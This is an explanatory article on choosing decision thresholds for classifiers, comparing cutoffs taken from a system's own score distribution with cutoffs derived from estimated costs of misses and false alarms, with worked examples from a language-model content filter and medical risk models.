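# Setting deployment thresholds: from a system's own scores or from estimates of harm

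## What a threshold does and where its value can come from

Many automated systems act when a number reaches a cutoff. An email filter estimates how likely each message is to be spam and moves the likely ones to another folder. A hospital's warning system pages a nurse when a patient's estimated risk passes some level, a bank declines a card payment that looks stolen, and a company that serves a language model blocks an answer before the user sees it. The number, called the score, comes from a statistical model and should rise with the chance of harm, illness or fraud. The threshold, or cutoff, is the score at or above which the system acts. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) write the decision for a case x with score s(x) and threshold τ as 1 (act) if s(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

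Producing a score and choosing a threshold are separate tasks. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a manual page for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, compares the first to asking how likely rain is tomorrow and the second to deciding whether to take an umbrella. By default, the library acts when the probability exceeds 0.5, though its own manual page describes such built-in rules as a poor fit for most uses. Google's beginner lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains that 0.5 is a bad choice when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, or when the thing being looked for is rare. Both conditions hold in nearly every case where people worry about thresholds.

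### One day of a filter

A hypothetical filter scores 1,000,000 language model outputs every day. To keep the arithmetic easy, the scores take only five values, and each is an accurate probability.

| Score | Outputs | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 7,000 | 700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01 | 90,000 | 900 | 89,100 |
| 0.001 | 900,000 | 900 | 899,100 |
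| Total | 1,000,000 | 4,400 | 995,600 |

Prevalence, the share of all cases that are truly harmful, is 4,400 in a million, or 0.44%. The bottom row contains 900 harmful outputs, as many as the top row, along with 899,100 harmless ones. The filter can catch those 900 only by blocking everything.

With the threshold at 0.1, the filter blocks the 10,000 outputs in the top three rows. Its flag rate (the share of all cases on which the system acts) is 1%. Every output then falls into one of four groups.

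| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 2,600 true positives | 7,400 false positives | 10,000 |
| Passed | 1,800 false negatives | 988,200 true negatives | 990,000 |

A false positive is a false alarm and a false negative is a missed case. A developer described one false alarm in *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. A customer had written in Portuguese that the time clock failed to register some employees who clocked in that day. OpenAI's moderation service flagged the message, with a violence score of 35.6%, most likely because the Portuguese verb for clocking in also means to beat. The developer then blocked only messages that scored above 50%. Many thresholds were probably set in a similar way.

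Two ratios summarise the table. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 2,600 of 10,000, or 26%. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 2,600 of 4,400, or 59%. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.5, the filter blocks 3,000 outputs. False alarms fall from 7,400 to 1,100 and precision rises to 63%, but misses rise from 1,800 to 2,500 and recall falls to 43%. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better score, because moving the threshold on the same model cannot do it.

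Precision also depends heavily on prevalence. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful. The best of the five models in the main ranking, Gemma-2-9B, flagged 27.2% of the harmless items and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones. On an evenly split test set, those rates give a precision of about 77%. In the million outputs above, where harmful cases are much rarer, the same rates would flag some 4,070 harmful outputs and about 271,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 1.5%.

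### When a score means what it seems to mean

The example assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often outputs are harmful. Of the 7,000 outputs with a score of 0.1, exactly one in ten is harmful. Calibration is separate from good ranking, because a model can score nearly every harmful output above nearly every harmless one and still give all of them the wrong probabilities.

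Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give a medical case where the difference matters. Two models, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and a study of two million British patients found that they ranked patients about equally well. NICE Framingham was slightly better at ranking but overestimated risk. If two clinics both used the traditional cutoff of 20%, the one using QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the one using NICE Framingham would select 206.

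Current moderation models are not well calibrated. All six general-purpose language models that Hu tested were overconfident. A standard repair, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds behind each score by one fitted constant, which pulls extreme scores towards the middle. It cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing the order of the cases. Guards, which are models built for moderation, tend to be better calibrated but are still not reliable. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.138 for one guard, Qwen3Guard, and 0.088 for their own.

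Some systems produce scores with almost no intermediate values, which leaves an operator little choice of threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons in text before it answers. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one. With so few scores in between, limiting false alarms to 1% of harmless traffic left the guard with only about a tenth of its recall. The label-only guard had a calibration error of 4.3%, which fitting a single temperature reduced to 1.5%.

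*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that someone with a calibrated score knows how to change the threshold when the harm from each kind of error changes, or when the mix of cases does. For a single fixed cutoff, the score has to be accurate as a probability only near that cutoff. Elsewhere, cases only need to fall on the correct side of it.

### How likely is not how bad

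A score of 0.1 gives the chance that an output is harmful, but not how severe the harm would be. One output at 0.1 might be a possible insult and another a possible set of working instructions for a poison, and a single threshold treats them identically. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the page of definitions from the EU's AI Act, defines "risk" as a combination of both the probability of harm and its severity.

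According to Google's guide *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters on its Gemini models rate content as having a high, medium, low or negligible probability of being unsafe, and they block content based on that rating alone. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up," though many readers would find the second sentence more severe.

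The company's cloud service does score probability and severity separately for each category of harm, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, and either score can be high while the other is low. In a sample response, a text gets 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content and 0.43 for its severity. By default, the programming interface uses both scores and blocks when either reaches the chosen level, while the web console uses probability alone. So if two customers both choose to block only "high", one using the interface's default and the other using the console, only the first will block content that is unlikely to be harmful but severe if it is.

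OpenAI's moderation service instead returns a score between 0 and 1 for each content category, representing the model's confidence that the category applies. Some categories are more serious versions of others, such as harassment with threats compared with harassment, so an operator can roughly account for severity by setting a lower cutoff for the more serious one. OpenAI advises customers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that cutoffs based on the scores may need recalibration when it upgrades the model.

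The million-output example has one class of harm and one score, so the only way to account for severity is to use outside information when choosing the threshold.

### Where the number comes from

One way to set a threshold is from the scores themselves. The operator looks at a day's traffic, decides to act on the top 1%, and uses the score at that position as the cutoff. In the example, the top 1% is 10,000 outputs and the cutoff is 0.1. This is a distribution-relative threshold, defined by a position among the observed scores. Setting it requires no labels or judgments about harm. It uses only the order of the cases, so the model can be overconfident without affecting which cases are selected, as long as the ranking is sound. Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions like this, made under a fixed quota, from decisions that treat each case alone. Under a quota, whether the filter blocks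 an output depends partly on what else came in that day.

The other source is an estimate of consequences. The operator estimates how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, called the cost ratio, and derives a harm-based threshold from it. An operator who judged a missed harmful output nine times as bad as a wrongly blocked harmless one would also arrive at 0.1, and the two filters would block the same 10,000 outputs that day. Unlike the first operator, the second needs calibrated scores, because the derivation treats 0.1 as a real probability.

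Between these sits a rule that is very common in practice. The operator collects cases whose true status is known, picks a statistic, and takes whichever threshold makes it largest. Google notes that users tune thresholds this way very often, and scikit-learn supplies a tool for it. The method looks objective, and it does use the truth about each case, which a top-1% rule never consults. The trouble is that every such statistic has a weighting of the two errors built in, and the same data can give very different answers:

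- Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is highest at 0.5 or 0.9, which tie at 99.64%. A filter that blocks nothing scores 99.56%, better than the 99.08% of the cutoff at 0.1.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, picks 0.5 and blocks 3,000 outputs.
- Balanced accuracy averages the share of harmful outputs caught and the share of harmless ones let through. It is the default in scikit-learn's tool. It picks 0.01 and blocks 100,000 outputs a day.

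Balanced accuracy sets such a strict threshold because it counts one missed harmful output as heavily as 226 false alarms, solely because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by that factor. That ratio might be right for some filter, but nobody has estimated it. Accuracy counts the two errors equally, which is no better justified, and Flores and colleagues found it to be the most common measure for such classifiers at two of the three 2024 machine-learning conferences they surveyed. F1 does no better in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which examines gates that either let a model's decision take effect or send it to a person. The cutoff that maximised F1 let through 97.2% of one model's decisions, and the paper concludes that such a cutoff is wrong by construction wherever a wrong action is worse than a review.

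The same habit exists in medicine. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) lists as a myth the belief that a statistician can calculate the best threshold directly from the data. Its example is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The threshold that minimises the number of wrong classifications is 31%, at which the model detects 88% of the cancers and correctly clears 85% of the women without cancer. A threshold that reflects estimated death and serious illness from each kind of error is 6%. At that threshold the model detects 98% of the cancers but gives more false alarms, correctly clearing 61% of the women without cancer.

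A model's own scores can set the relative weight of different errors without anyone picking a threshold. The area under the ROC curve is a popular measure of how well a model ranks cases across all possible cutoffs. Flores and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by David Hand, explain that for calibrated scores it amounts to an average loss over many cost ratios, and that the model's scores determine the mix of those ratios. The scores therefore determine how much a missed cancer counts against a false alarm, although the model's training included no information about either cost.

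The same complaint applies more plainly to a top-1% rule. With the cutoff at 0.1, 1,800 harmful outputs reach users every day. A harm-based rule lets them through because somebody judged that catching more would block too many harmless answers, and that judgement can be challenged, whereas the top-1% rule lets them through because 10,000 other outputs had higher scores. Setting the cutoff from what the system now produces may make its present behaviour the definition of acceptable.

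## Taking a cutoff from the scores a system produces

How far that worry applies depends on the rule used to set the cutoff. Operators have at least five ways to turn a batch of scores into a cutoff without considering harm, and these produce different cutoffs on the same traffic.

### A percentile or a fixed number of cases

For a percentile rule, the operator collects a batch of recent scores and picks a share q of cases to act on. If G(s) is the share of cases scoring s or higher, the threshold is the lowest score at which G(s) is at most q. In the million-output example with q = 1%, that score is 0.1, and the filter blocks 10,000 outputs with the 59% recall and 26% precision given earlier. Setting q = 2% would give the same cutoff, because 90,000 outputs tie at the next score down and including them would raise the flag rate to 10%. Ties matter more for guards whose scores are nearly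 all zero or one.

The rule needs only scores, so an AI laboratory can calibrate a filter this way on ordinary chat traffic. An operator who computes the threshold once and keeps it (a frozen threshold) fixes the score, while one who recomputes it as new scores arrive (a rolling threshold) fixes the flag rate, or at least caps it. Suppose the number of outputs in each of the top three rows of the example doubled one day, and the bottom row shrank by the same total. A filter frozen at 0.1 would block 20,000 outputs. A rolling threshold would rise to 0.5 and block 6,000, because also blocking the outputs tied at 0.1 would push the flag rate past 1%.

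A top-K rule fixes the number of cases instead of the share, so the operator acts on the K highest scores whatever the total. This keeps the workload constant, but the cutoff, recall and precision vary with traffic. With K at 10,000 and twice the usual traffic in the usual mix, the filter would reach its limit partway through the outputs scored 0.1, and recall would fall from 59% to 48%. With half the usual traffic, it would block everything scored 0.1 or above and then another 5,000 outputs scored 0.01, blocking 4,950 harmless ones to stop 50 harmful ones.

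### Distance from the mean

Another rule flags any score more than two or three standard deviations above the mean, where the standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. This rule also needs only a batch of scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, it would predictably flag about 2.3% of them at two standard deviations and 0.13% at three.

The distribution of filter scores is far from a bell curve. In the example, the mean is 0.0044 and the standard deviation is about 0.037. A cutoff two standard deviations above the mean is 0.078 and blocks 10,000 outputs. A cutoff three standard deviations above the mean is 0.115 and blocks 3,000, more than twice as many as a bell curve predicts.

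The rule holds the multiple constant, but the extreme scores it is supposed to catch also raise the standard deviation. Suppose an attack replaces 2,000 outputs from the bottom row with 2,000 that score 0.9. The standard deviation rises to about 0.055, and the two-deviation cutoff rises from 0.078 to 0.115. The filter then passes all 7,000 outputs that score 0.1, including 700 harmful ones that it would have blocked before the attack.

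*Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Perini, Bürkner and Klami, 2022) compares 21 rules that derive a cutoff from the scores alone. One of them sets the cutoff at the third quartile (the score that three-quarters of cases do not exceed) plus 1.5 times the gap between the first and third quartiles. This rule fails badly here because nine in ten outputs score 0.001. Both quartiles are therefore 0.001, the gap is zero, and the cutoff is also 0.001. A filter that blocked everything above it would block 100,000 outputs a day.

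### An assumed share of anomalies

Anomaly detection is the search for cases unlike the rest, such as an intrusion in a computer network or ice on a wind turbine's blades, usually without labelled examples. The scores only rank cases by how unusual they are. To turn these scores into decisions, the user typically supplies a guess at the share of anomalies in the data, a setting called "contamination".

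PyOD's *API CheatSheet*, the reference page for a Python library of anomaly detectors, lists a default of 0.1 for the assumed share of anomalies. When the user fits a detector, the library sets the threshold at the score that separates the most unusual tenth of the training cases from the rest. Unsupervised detectors ignore labels even if the user has some. scikit-learn's detector based on random trees has the same setting, and the user can enter a share of up to one half or choose an automatic rule. The assumed share fixes the flag rate only on the training data. The threshold stays the same on later data, so the flag rate can change.

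Applying the default of 0.1 to the million outputs would block 100,000 of them. This would catch 3,500 harmful outputs, or 80%, at a precision of 3.5%. The default is about 23 times the true prevalence of 0.44%, but the filter would still make many errors with the correct share. With ties broken at random, it would block 4,400 outputs, of which about 2,040 would be harmful. As Perini and colleagues explain, the correct share identifies every anomaly only if the detector ranks all of them above every normal case. Otherwise, flagging as many cases as there are true anomalies just makes the number of misses equal the number of false alarms, here about 2,360 each, and there is no particular reason to want them equal.

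In practice, the share of anomalies is usually unknown. Perini and colleagues estimate it by scoring every case with ten detectors, grouping cases with similar sets of scores, and working out how many of the most extreme groups are likely to be anomalous. The user estimates how likely it is that there are no anomalies and how likely it is that they exceed 15% of the data, which is easier than estimating the share itself. Across 22 datasets, the method's estimates of the share were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 for the best of the 21 rival rules. In a quarter of cases, the estimated share gave a better F1 than the true share because the detectors' rankings were imperfect.

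This approach improves on guessing, and PyThresh, a toolkit built to work with PyOD, offers many score-based rules for the same purpose. The approach would still be a poor way to set the filter's threshold, because an error of 2.6 percentage points across a million outputs is 26,000 outputs, about six times the number of harmful ones.

### The flag rate of an earlier version

OpenAI warns its moderation customers that an old cutoff may not suit a new version of a model. One fix is to run both versions on the same traffic and set the new cutoff so that the new version flags the same share as the old one. The operator needs the old flag rate and a batch of new scores, but no labels. Users see about as many blocks as before, and reviewers get about as many cases.

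The drawback of matching the old version's flag rate is that the rate reflects that version's errors. Suppose the new version ranks the million outputs perfectly, with all 4,400 harmful ones at the top. Matching the old rate of 1% would still block 10,000 outputs, 5,600 of them harmless. A better model should let the operator block fewer harmless outputs, but matching the old rate limits how much users benefit from that improvement.

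Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, tested whether thresholds that match a classifier's flag rate to that of human annotators still give accurate counts on new text. The classifier marks which of 19 values, such as security or achievement, a sentence in a news article or party manifesto appeals to. They set the thresholds on one set of documents, then applied them unchanged to 14,569 new sentences. The classifier found 39% too few mentions of values with the default threshold of 0.5 and 28% too many with a threshold tuned for F1. With the matched thresholds, its count was within 1% of the true total.

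Thresholds matched on all the languages combined gave the wrong totals for individual languages. Annotators had found a value in 86% of the Hebrew sentences but only 30% of the French and English ones. An operator who matches a new filter to an old one on all traffic combined should probably expect similar errors for each country or type of user.

Yeste and Rosso were also counting, which tolerates errors better than filtering does. If a classifier misses one mention of security and wrongly marks another passage as one, the count is still correct. But if a filter lets through instructions for a poison, wrongly blocking a harmless recipe does not offset that error.

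### The cost ratio behind a cutoff

None of these rules refers to harm, but a cutoff still implies something about how bad a miss is compared with a false block. Of ten outputs that score 0.1, one is harmful on average, so blocking them all makes sense only if a miss is at least nine times as bad as a false block. Of a hundred outputs that score 0.01, one is harmful on average, so letting them all pass makes sense only if a miss is at most 99 times as bad. The top-1% rule blocks the first group and passes the second, so whoever adopts it is acting as if a miss were between 9 and 99 times as bad as a false block.

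Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) interpret medical thresholds the same way in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*. On their reading, a doctor who treats at a risk of 0.1 accepts nine false positives for each true positive. The range in the example is wide only because the scores take five values, and it would narrow almost to a single value if the scores were finely graded.

Nobody chose that range, and it changes under a rolling threshold. On the day when the top three rows doubled, the cutoff rose to 0.5, which implies a ratio between 1 and 9, even though harmful outputs had become more common and were no less harmful.

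The calculation depends on calibration. A top-1% rule works on badly calibrated scores, but an operator who has only those scores cannot tell what trade-off the rule involves.

### Rules tuned on labelled cases

An operator with labels can instead tune the threshold to a statistic, and simple arithmetic gives the exact weights hidden in each one.

When scores are calibrated, a cutoff of 0.5 minimises the number of errors and so maximises accuracy. It gives both kinds of error equal weight, and Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing this would treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

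Medical researchers often choose the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test clears. Maximizing the index always gives the same threshold as maximizing balanced accuracy, so in the example the threshold is 0.01 and the hidden ratio is again 226. In general, the ratio is (1 − P)/P, where P is the prevalence.

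William Youden, who proposed the index in 1950, wrote that it treats the two errors as equally undesirable. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this is true only when half the population is ill. In his invented example, a test has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups of 120 people, one with a prevalence of 25% and the other 75%. The index selects the same threshold for both groups. In the first group, this amounts to counting a missed patient as three times as bad as a false alarm, and in the second, the reverse. A doctor who weighed the errors equally would choose a higher threshold in the first group than in the second.

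Smits doubts that any oncologist would mind a missed lung cancer more in women than in men because fewer women have the disease. He objects to using the index by default, but accepts that its weighting can be reasonable. In screening for a rare disease, where a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, it is reasonable to weight misses heavily. It is also reasonable to weight false alarms heavily when most people tested are ill and a positive result leads to an invasive procedure.

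The index is still used. *Assessment of Ultrasound-Controlled Diagnostic Methods for Thyroid Lesions and Their Associated Costs*, a study at a Spanish university hospital, set its cutoffs for predicting thyroid cancer by maximising the index, then compared the diagnostic methods by combining the index with each method's price. The study counted the cost of testing explicitly, but how common cancer was among its patients determined the harm it assigned to a missed cancer relative to a false alarm.

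The hidden weight in F1 depends on how good the model is. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that with calibrated scores, the best threshold for F1 is half the best F1 the model can achieve. In the example, the best F1 is 0.514, so the threshold is 0.257 and the filter blocks everything scored 0.5 or above. A cutoff of 0.257 implies that a miss is about 2.9 times as bad as a false block.

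Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold cannot exceed 0.5. A perfect model would have an F1 of 1 and an implied cost ratio of 1. Lipton and colleagues show that maximising F1 means flagging everything when a model is useless and gives every output the same score, here 0.0044. The filter would then block all one million outputs, with an implied cost ratio of about 227. As the model gets worse, the rule puts more weight on each miss, although the harm of a miss has not changed.

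The cutoff that maximizes F1 also depends on the other outputs in the batch. An output with a score of 0.1 is flagged if that is the highest score in its batch, but not if the batch also contains many outputs at 0.5, because the best F1 is then about two-thirds and the threshold about one-third. Lipton and colleagues contrast this with cost-based decisions, where the cutoff depends on the costs of the two kinds of error and not on how the model did on the rest of the batch.

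The table below compares the rules on the same million outputs. Its last column shows how many times worse a miss would have to be than a false block for the rule to make sense.

| Rule | Blocked | Harmful outputs caught | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest errors | 1,000 or 3,000 (tie) | 900 or 1,900 | 1 |
| Best F1 | 3,000 | 1,900 | 2.9 |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 3,000 | 1,900 | 1 to 9 |
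| Anomaly share set to true prevalence | 4,400 | about 2,040 | 9 |
| Top 1% | 10,000 | 2,600 | 9 to 99 |
| Anomaly share left at 10% | 100,000 | 3,500 | 99 to 999 |
| Best Youden index | 100,000 | 3,500 | 226 |

### When ranking is enough

There are still good reasons to set a cutoff from scores, and the most common is probably that there are no labels. A filter has scores on its first day, but judgments of its outputs arrive slowly and cost money. For rare events the problem can last for years because, as Perini and colleagues remark, nobody wants to break a machine on purpose to see what its failures look like.

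Percentile and top-K rules also still work when scores are poorly calibrated, whereas an operator who applied a carefully derived cutoff of 0.1 to inflated scores could block far more than intended. A crude rule can also give the right cutoff. In the example, anyone who thinks a miss is between 9 and 99 times as bad as a false block should choose the same cutoff as the top-1% rule, and many people would struggle to estimate the ratio more precisely than that.

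If people review every flagged case, staff capacity also limits how many cases the operator can usefully flag. Two hundred reviewers who each handle 50 cases a day can review 10,000, so flagging 100,000 would only create a backlog. Such a limit can still be set too low, as when U.S. Bank capped its money-laundering alerts to suit its staffing.

Top-K is easiest to justify when a decision is rationed, such as who gets a hospital's intensive-care beds, because choosing one case leaves less for the others. Flores and colleagues call decisions without this constraint independent. When 50 patients need intensive care and there are 20 beds, the hospital has to compare patients, and a good ranking is most of what it needs. This assumes that more people would benefit than there are places. If only 12 patients need intensive care, a rule that always fills 20 beds gives eight of them to people who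 don't need them.

Researchers often evaluate models without regard to this distinction, according to a survey by Flores and colleagues. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with a two-way classifier, 55.8% at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, reported accuracy, which is measured at one fixed threshold. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported the area under the ROC curve, which Flores and colleagues class as a measure for rationed decisions with an uncertain quota. Fewer than 15% used the measures they recommend for independent decisions with an uncertain threshold, which they believe are the most common in practice.

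The counts are plausible, and a handful of manual checks broadly supported them. The claim about which situation is most common has less support. A stronger model classified the overwhelming majority of decisions in these papers as independent, but the team left that result out of its summary because classifying them required more complex reasoning. The survey's data on how researchers score their models are also only indirect evidence of how operators choose cutoffs.

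If the example filter sends its 10,000 flagged outputs to human reviewers, a top-K rule is sensible because the reviewers' time is limited. If it blocks them automatically, blocking one output doesn't prevent it from blocking another, so the number blocked should depend on how much worse the operator thinks a miss is than a false block. An operator who thinks a miss is only five times as bad should block just the 3,000 outputs at 0.5 and above, and one who thinks it is 200 times as bad should block 100,000.

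## Deriving a cutoff from the harm of each error

An operator who has settled on a cost ratio can turn it into a cutoff by comparing two expected costs. Suppose a case has probability p of being a true case. If the system acts, it either catches a true case, at cost C_TP, or raises a false alarm, at cost C_FP, so the expected cost is p × C_TP + (1 − p) × C_FP. If the system does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN + (1 − p) × C_TN, where C_FN is the cost of a miss and C_TN the cost of rightly leaving a case alone. The two are equal at

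t = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP)

and at higher probabilities acting is cheaper. Leaving a harmless case alone usually costs nothing, so C_TN drops out. The difference C_FN − C_TP is the benefit of acting on a true case, B_TP. The system should therefore act when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + B_TP).

The cost ratio is B_TP divided by C_FP, and a ratio of R gives a cutoff of 1/(1 + R). Ratios of 9, 19 and 99 give cutoffs of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. Nobody has to put a price on a poisoning, because only the ratio affects the cutoff. The cutoff does not depend on prevalence or on the scores of other cases, so the number of flagged cases can rise when harm becomes more common.

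### Origins in medicine and machine learning

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this rule in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1975. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Limit Regret in Binary Treatment Choice with Misspecified Plug-In Predictors*, know of no earlier derivation. Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor who can order no more tests should treat it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their answer as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first, which replaces the single cutoff with two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower cutoff, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between.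 A filter that can send doubtful outputs to a human reviewer also has two cutoffs, with review between them.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) brought the rule to machine learning. Programmers who cared more about one error than the other usually changed the mix of cases in the training data. Elkan advised them to leave the data unchanged and weigh the harm of each error after training, using the estimated probabilities. A bank can then reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would do more harm than refusing a legitimate one.

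Elkan also warned that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. The cost table for a well-known set of German loan data assigned a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was, so both refusals should cost the same. With either the original table or a corrected one, the bank should refuse applicants whose risk of default exceeds one in six, because the cutoff depends only on the difference in cost between lending and refusing. But the original table gives the wrong totals, so a bank that used it to compare a good year with a bad one would get the wrong answer.

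### Ovarian tumours

Wynants and colleagues used this formula to derive their 6% threshold for ovarian tumours. Their model, ADNEX, estimates the risk that a tumour is malignant from the woman's age, a blood marker, ultrasound findings and the type of hospital. They measured the harm of each outcome as the percentage of women who would die or become severely ill. They put this at 95% for a missed cancer, because treatment starts late and a general surgeon or gynaecologist often provides it instead of a specialist cancer unit, and at 15% for a detected cancer. They put it at 5% for a false alarm, because removing a benign tumour can cause complications, and at 0% for a correctly cleared woman, because ultrasound is very safe. Detecting a cancer therefore reduces harm by 95 − 15 = 80 percentage points, so the cutoff is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

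In the data on which they tested the model, 41% of the tumours were malignant. Applying their detection rates and costs to 1,000 such women gives these results:

| Cutoff | Cancers missed | False alarms | Women who die or become severely ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 80 |
| 10% | 12 | 177 | 80 |
| 31% (fewest errors) | 49 | 89 | 105 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 143 |

The 6% cutoff produces 100 more errors than the 31% cutoff, yet about 25 fewer women die or become severely ill. Most of the extra errors are operations on benign tumours, and one in twenty of those operations goes badly.

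The 6% cutoff is specific to one action and one health system. Wynants and colleagues would accept a lower cutoff for sending a woman for a scan than for operating on her. They would consider a false alarm more harmful where waiting lists for specialists are long, because it delays treatment for someone else.

### The filter with a ratio of 19

Suppose the operator of the example filter judges missing a harmful output to be 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The cutoff is then 1/20, or 0.05. No output scores between 0.05 and 0.1, so on the first day the filter blocks the same 10,000 outputs as the top-1% rule. In the table, each false block counts as one unit of harm and each miss as 19.

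| Policy | Harmful outputs missed | Harmless outputs blocked | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 4,400 | 0 | 83,600 |
| Block scores of 0.9 | 3,500 | 100 | 66,600 |
| Block 0.5 and above | 2,500 | 1,100 | 48,600 |
| Block 0.1 and above | 1,800 | 7,400 | 41,600 |
| Block 0.01 and above | 900 | 96,500 | 113,600 |
| Block everything | 0 | 995,600 | 995,600 |

The two rules give different cutoffs when traffic changes. On the day when the counts in the top three rows doubled, the harm-based filter would block 20,000 outputs and a rolling top-1% filter only 6,000. The rolling filter would spare 12,600 harmless outputs but let through 1,400 more harmful ones. If letting through a harmful output is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the rolling filter's total harm would be 14,000 units higher. A top-1% cutoff fixed on the first day would do as well as the harm-based one, because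 neither would move.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers usually make this comparison in units of true cases found. For n patients and a cutoff t, net benefit is

TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, liken the last term to an exchange rate, which converts false positives into the currency of true ones. At a cutoff of 0.05 the rate is 1/19. The filter's 7,400 false blocks therefore cancel about 390 of the 2,600 harmful outputs it catches, which leaves a net benefit of about 2,210 per million. A filter that caught 2,210 harmful outputs and never blocked a harmless one would be equally good.

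A decision curve plots net benefit against the cutoff, with one line for the model, one for acting on everybody and one for acting on nobody. The guide's invented example concerns men whose blood test suggests prostate cancer, most of whom do not have the dangerous, high-grade kind. Doctors usually biopsy them all. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a cutoff of 10%. At that cutoff, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancers. Only a doctor with a cutoff below 2% or 3% would do better to biopsy everyone.

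For the example filter, blocking everything is better than blocking nothing only when the cutoff is below the prevalence of 0.44%. A cutoff that low treats a miss as more than 226 times as harmful as a false alarm, a ratio few operators would choose.

Some researchers mistakenly recommend a cutoff from the part of a decision curve where their model does best. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) describes a cancer model that shows a benefit at cutoffs between 25% and 50%, although doctors typically order a biopsy at around 10%. At 10% the model does worse than performing a biopsy on everyone, so doctors should not use it. Raising the cutoff to 25% would make the model look better only by giving less weight to a missed cancer. A higher point on the curve doesn't mark a better cutoff either, because the exchange rate between missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies changes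 with the cutoff. Millard and colleagues show that net benefits at different cutoffs are comparable only under special assumptions.

### What miscalibrated scores do to the rule

The formula treats a score of 0.05 as a one-in-twenty chance that an output is harmful. Suppose an overconfident model doubles every log-odds, a distortion that temperature scaling can correct. Outputs with a true probability of 0.9 now score 0.99, those at 0.5 still score 0.5, those at 0.1 score 0.012, and those at 0.01 score 0.0001. Their order is unchanged, so a top-1% rule still blocks the same 10,000 outputs. The harm-based cutoff of 0.05 now blocks only 3,000, which lets through another 700 harmful outputs and raises total harm from 41,600 to 48,600. The operator still believes that the cutoff treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false block, but the filter's decisions now correspond to a ratio of nine at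 most.

Inflated scores can do more damage. If developers trained the filter on data in which 4.2% of outputs were harmful, instead of 0.44%, it would overstate the odds of harm about tenfold. An output with a true probability of 0.01 would then score 0.09, and the filter would block 100,000 outputs. The resulting harm would be 113,600, compared with 83,600 if the filter were switched off. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* describes the general pattern, in which overestimated risks can make a model worse than treating nobody when the cutoff is above the prevalence, and underestimated risks can make it worse than treating everybody when the cutoff is below the prevalence.

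This situation is common. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* points out that developers of many medical models deliberately train them on a more even mix of sick and healthy people than doctors will see. Elkan's correction for such a change in prevalence in effect multiplies the odds behind each score by the new odds of harm and divides by the old. It assumes that harmful and harmless outputs each look the same as they did in training. His other remedy leaves the scores alone and moves the cutoff. The operator uses labelled cases to find the score at which one output in twenty is actually harmful, then acts on outputs with that score or higher. For the overconfident model above, that score is about 0.0028.

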